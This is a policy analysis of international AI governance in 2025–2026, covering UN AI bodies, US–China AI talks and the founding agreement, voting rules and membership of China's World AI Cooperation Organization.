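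The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, so the result was a rebuff to the United States but not an endorsement of China. At the vote, the EU and Britain insisted on the Panel's independence, while China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

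*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered the American objection by saying that regulation stays with "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN provides platforms for cooperation. Ma Zhaoxu, China's vice foreign minister, spoke straight after Kratsios and supported "the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance". Secretary-General António Guterres said the two bodies would give every country "a seat at the table", according to the UN transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

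Gill is more convincing about the bodies as they stand, because a panel that may not prescribe anything can hardly dictate. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction, since Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" in the same debate and the 2027 review could expand what the two bodies do. But the Assembly still could not bind the United States, and staying away leaves more of the drafting to China. CSIS points out that countering Chinese influence in international bodies is one of the aims of the administration's own AI Action Plan.

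The United States and China both appeal to sovereignty, holding that each state should regulate AI at home as it chooses. China concludes that states therefore need an equal say in common rules, while the United States concludes that there should be no common rule-maker. The principle of sovereignty alone is not enough to decide between these conclusions. A country with its own AI industry can do without common rules more easily than one that has to import its models.

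At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios offered such countries a "sovereign" AI built on American technology as an alternative, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. Four months later, Washington's order on Anthropic's models showed how much such sovereignty depends on the seller's government, as it would with a Chinese system.

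### Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called at the session for the UN to be the "main channel" and for a focus on capacity-building, and invoked digital sovereignty, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

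The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, were more cautious in their summary, published as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They saw emerging agreement that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks, that gaps in computing power and skills persist, that human rights must apply throughout a system's life, and that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". They called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", which describes a place to meet, a much smaller role than a main channel for making rules.

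There was less agreement on human rights than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China or of the Group of Friends. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China at the UN earlier in the year, so a bloc's silence does not mean that every member objects. Japan's statement also left out human rights, so the divide is not simply between democracies and other states.

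The Panel presented its first report, which 40 experts completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report describes more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary, and says that sound ways to evaluate autonomous agents are lacking. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports a proposal from the session for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link such schemes without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by 2027. Chatham House expects this to help countries outside the US-Chinese rivalry, but sees no way for it to bind the United States or China.

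This work is useful, and it roughly matches what China's premise about inclusion implies, that a forum open to every state can agree on a vocabulary and on the need for training. The UN has not yet produced a rule that a frontier developer would have to follow.

### China's own use of other forums

China has also taken part in AI governance talks outside the UN. Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, which criticised exclusive groups, China attended Britain's invitation-only AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's declaration, which the United States refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, both countries were among the 86 that backed a declaration without concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

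This record is not in itself hypocritical. CSIS finds that China took much the same position at Bletchley and Paris as at the UN, and calling for the UN to be the "main" channel leaves room for others. China also had no veto over where Britain or France held a summit. But it chose to hold its own high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, ten days after the Geneva session, and to found WAICO outside the UN.

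China's bilateral talks with the United States are a harder case. Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and in September their officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

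China has a good defence for holding separate talks with the United States. The United States rejects AI governance through the UN, so China has to talk to it somewhere else, and two governments can react to an incident faster than 193. Exchanging views also imposes no rules on anyone. But by arguing this, China partly concedes the objection that the states building frontier AI can move faster alone. If the talks moved from exchanging views to setting limits on the most advanced models, other countries would face terms they had no part in drafting, which China objects to when richer countries do it.

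The incident channel already raises this problem. A country whose hospitals run on an American or Chinese model has good reason to want to know when that model fails dangerously, but it is not included in the channel.

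## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Countries left out of the US-Chinese talks can apply to join WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day China released the Action Plan. Li complained that global AI governance was "still fragmented", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

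Xi took up the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day, Xi announced the organisation at the opening of that year's conference. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37.

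The headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the state news agency's report of Xi's announcement, was premature, because the agreement takes effect only once three states have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The agreement still needed two more ratifications to enter into force, so the organisation these members had signed up to did not yet legally exist.

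### Who signed and who stayed out

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the fullest list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It lists the first 37 signatories, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia signed in the first group, and Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania in the second.

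The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and every member of the European Union are missing from the list of signatories. So are many countries that China would count as part of the Global South, among them India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Argentina. The list does include all nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation that joined its 2025 declaration on AI, which did not list India either.

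According to an estimate by a Chinese science exchange centre, repeated by SESEC, the 37 states account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. At least a third of those people live in China. Resolution 78/311 is a better comparison. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, and about a quarter as many governments have signed the WAICO agreement. Other governments attended the Shanghai conference without signing. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

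The absence of EU members is easy to explain. They already have binding rules of their own in the AI Act, as Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out in an analysis of the agreement. Nigeria and Mexico are also absent but have no comparable law. They may be waiting to see whether the organisation does anything.

### The agreement, article by article

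Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand international cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal jointly with its risks. Magliveras's list of these purposes does not include human rights, although the General Assembly included them in Resolution 78/311. The agreement binds WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights, but this is a much less direct commitment.

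Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI, as the General Assembly did with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also lists WAICO's functions:

- matching supply and demand among members
- cooperating on capacity-building
- aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source development
- promoting global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework"
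- working with other international organisations.

Suppose Zambia, one of the signatories, wants software that reads chest X-rays in district clinics. WAICO could put Zambia's health ministry in touch with suppliers, train technicians and help officials write rules for its use. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so the supplier would probably be Chinese. None of WAICO's listed functions would oblige Zambia to accept, but accepting could leave it dependent on one supplier.

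Articles 5 and 6 create a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary session, with regard to "equitable geographical distribution". It may set up subsidiary bodies and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Companies and civil society groups are not on SESEC's list of possible observers, so the organisation is more purely multilateral than the Global Dialogue, where they can speak.

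Article 9 does, however, allow WAICO to accept contributions from corporations, as well as from governments, international organisations and individuals. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. If a company that sells AI to members offered a donation, the Council would have to decide whether the company was buying influence over the standards or the matchmaking.

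Members also pay annual dues, on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for cooperation between postal services. The UPU sorts its members into ten classes, with an extra class for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council could also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The amounts are still to come, and Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model.

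Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Taiwan is therefore unlikely to be admitted, despite the relevance of its chip factories, because China denies that it is a state. Under Article 17, a member can leave with at least a year's notice and must pay what it owes. Members take on few obligations, which makes the agreement easier to sign but makes signing it weaker evidence of a government's commitment.

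### How many votes carry a decision

Under Article 7, the Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members and decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

With the original 29 signatories, two-thirds is 19⅓, so 20 members must attend. If all 20 vote, two-thirds of them is 13⅓, so 14 votes carry the decision. The same calculation gives the following figures for other sizes of membership, provided that everyone who attends also votes:

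| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three. But 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one out of two is half. Both figures reach two-thirds if one of the members present abstains and the Council does not count abstentions, since 13 out of 19 is about 68%.

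The General Assembly's rules of procedure count only members who vote for or against as "present and voting". If WAICO's Council follows that practice, fewer than 13 votes could be enough. With 20 members present and ten abstaining, a decision would need only seven. The Council could settle the point in its own rules of procedure, which it cannot adopt until the agreement is in force.

Unlike in the Security Council, China has no veto under this system. In a full meeting of 38 members, 26 others could outvote it. This formal equality fits what China asks for in the Initiative. It is less certain that members would be willing to outvote China, because it hosts the organisation and will probably provide much of the training and technology they joined to get.

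Magliveras is more worried about the early period. With three members, the organisation could operate as little more than a bilateral arrangement. The first few states to ratify, which already include China, could also set the financial regulations, the scale of dues and the rules of procedure before the other signatories had a vote. China could avoid this problem by delaying the first Council session until most signatories had ratified, and it has good reason to do so if it is serious about giving states an equal say in the rules.

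### A body outside the UN

The central objection to WAICO is that China founded it outside the UN while calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. In the Initiative, China supported discussing an international institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is an independent organisation that states can choose to join. Li's complaint about fragmentation strengthens the objection, since WAICO is another place where governments discuss AI.

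From the beginning, China presented the proposed body as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. WAICO's functions under Article 3 include promoting convergence with UN processes, which supports that description. According to SESEC, its priorities also include helping the UN play a better role and carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

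"Convergence" is a weak commitment, though. It could mean that WAICO adapts to what the UN agrees, or that the UN adopts what WAICO has already worked out. As Magliveras reports it, the clause does not make WAICO answerable to the General Assembly or require it to follow UN decisions.

Guterres helped China somewhat by attending the ceremony and calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, as Xinhua reported. But the remark links WAICO to China's own proposal without giving it a place in the UN system. It also overstates that link, because the Initiative's clause on institutions pointed towards the UN. In the same speech, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO offers a seat to every state that applies successfully, but most states have not applied, and rules agreed by 38 governments would not meet that standard.

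The better defence of WAICO is that capacity-building does not require every country to take part. Forty countries can train engineers together without imposing anything on the other 150. The UN's new bodies produce reports and hold discussions, but neither has a programme for putting X-ray software into clinics. If WAICO mainly does practical work of this kind, it supplements the UN.

The defence is much less convincing for aligning governance rules and technical standards, which overlaps with the work of the Global Dialogue and the ITU. Some members also hope WAICO will play a bigger role. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that it could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI worldwide. If it did, it would rival the UN's "main channel", even if its founders had not intended it to.

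China could also have asked the General Assembly to create the organisation. American opposition might not have stopped it, since it did not stop the appointment of the Scientific Panel. But every UN member would then have had a say in the organisation's mandate and budget, and the negotiations could have diluted China's proposals. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that China alone devised and has so far carried out. At a government press conference in June, China said it was practising multilateralism and responding to the Global South's call to close the digital divide (CGTN, 2026). Its reasons for wanting an organisation do not explain why it had to be outside the UN.

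Governments founded the UPU in 1874, before the UN existed, and it became a UN specialised agency by agreement in 1948. WAICO could seek a similar agreement with the UN, with regular reports and a clear division of work. That would answer the objection better than the present wording on convergence.

### Chinese standards and UN votes

Critics expect China to use WAICO to get what it would not get from the UN. Magliveras cites Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026) for the suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. The concern is that members would largely agree on standards and positions in Shanghai before they meet other countries in Geneva or New York.

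In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Central European research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can matter without replacing other forums. By bringing governments together, training officials and coordinating research, it can gradually make China's approach look normal, and members can then promote that approach elsewhere. He warns that this approach rests on cyber sovereignty and defers to state control of information.

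This is plausible for training. An official who learns to regulate AI from Chinese instructors may well bring home Chinese risk categories, including the idea that a model's answers about politics are a security matter. But the scale is modest so far. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, which is about 27 a year for each of the other 37 founding members, even if no other country receives any. Neither these places nor the AI-powered weather warning system he also promised clearly depends on WAICO.

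Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that norm-setting is the right place to start and, on present evidence, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. Standards may spread less through documents than through the infrastructure and models that members adopt. If so, China would exert influence mainly through technology such as the X-ray software in Zambia's clinics, and could do so without a vote in the Council. Blablová also sees a possible benefit, which is that WAICO could encourage better testing, since some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

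This kind of influence depends on Chinese companies continuing to supply cheap, open models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the same collection that open models attract users but give their makers little pricing power, so companies may lack the money to keep up. WAICO might help by bringing them paying customers for services built on the models, though that would give members another reason to ask whose interests its matchmaking serves.

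Magliveras goes further than the other critics by imagining WAICO producing binding rules that could become a cornerstone of a legal instrument drafted by the Scientific Panel. Neither step looks likely under the present texts. WAICO's listed functions are to align, coordinate and build consensus, which falls well short of the power to make laws for members. The Panel would also need a new mandate from the General Assembly before it could draft law.

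Blablová expects WAICO to build a "standing constituency" for China at the UN. Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, too few to pass anything alone. China already works with the Group of 77, which is more than three times as large, so WAICO adds little to China's voting strength. It could be more useful in drafting, because a group that meets regularly in Shanghai and has a secretariat to prepare papers can bring agreed wording to negotiations where many small delegations have no text of their own. The EU also works this way, and the practice is legitimate as long as members are free to disagree.

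The members' stated reasons for joining are more practical. Serbia's government expected WAICO to advance scientific cooperation, knowledge sharing and joint research, according to Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026). The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states with six members among the first signatories, valued a platform that takes account of countries still building their digital capacity. But its notice, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. These statements fit the agreement, but a government that had joined to support China at the UN would be unlikely to say so.

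Members can also follow rules made elsewhere. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the EU, which would require them to apply its AI Act. Kenya stayed out of the 2012 telecommunications treaty but signed the WAICO agreement, which suggests that a government can want Chinese training and technology without wanting states to run the internet. The American chip rule of November 2026 covers countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which gives them a reason to want a second supplier whether or not they agree with China's views on governance.

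Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the new body, but dozens have since signed up to it, including several large ones with close ties to the West. The signatures do not show how much those governments will pay, whether their parliaments will ratify, or whether they prefer WAICO to the UN. Ambassadors in China signed for several of the later countries, and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam. An ambassador's signature is as valid as a minister's, but by 9 November only China had ratified.
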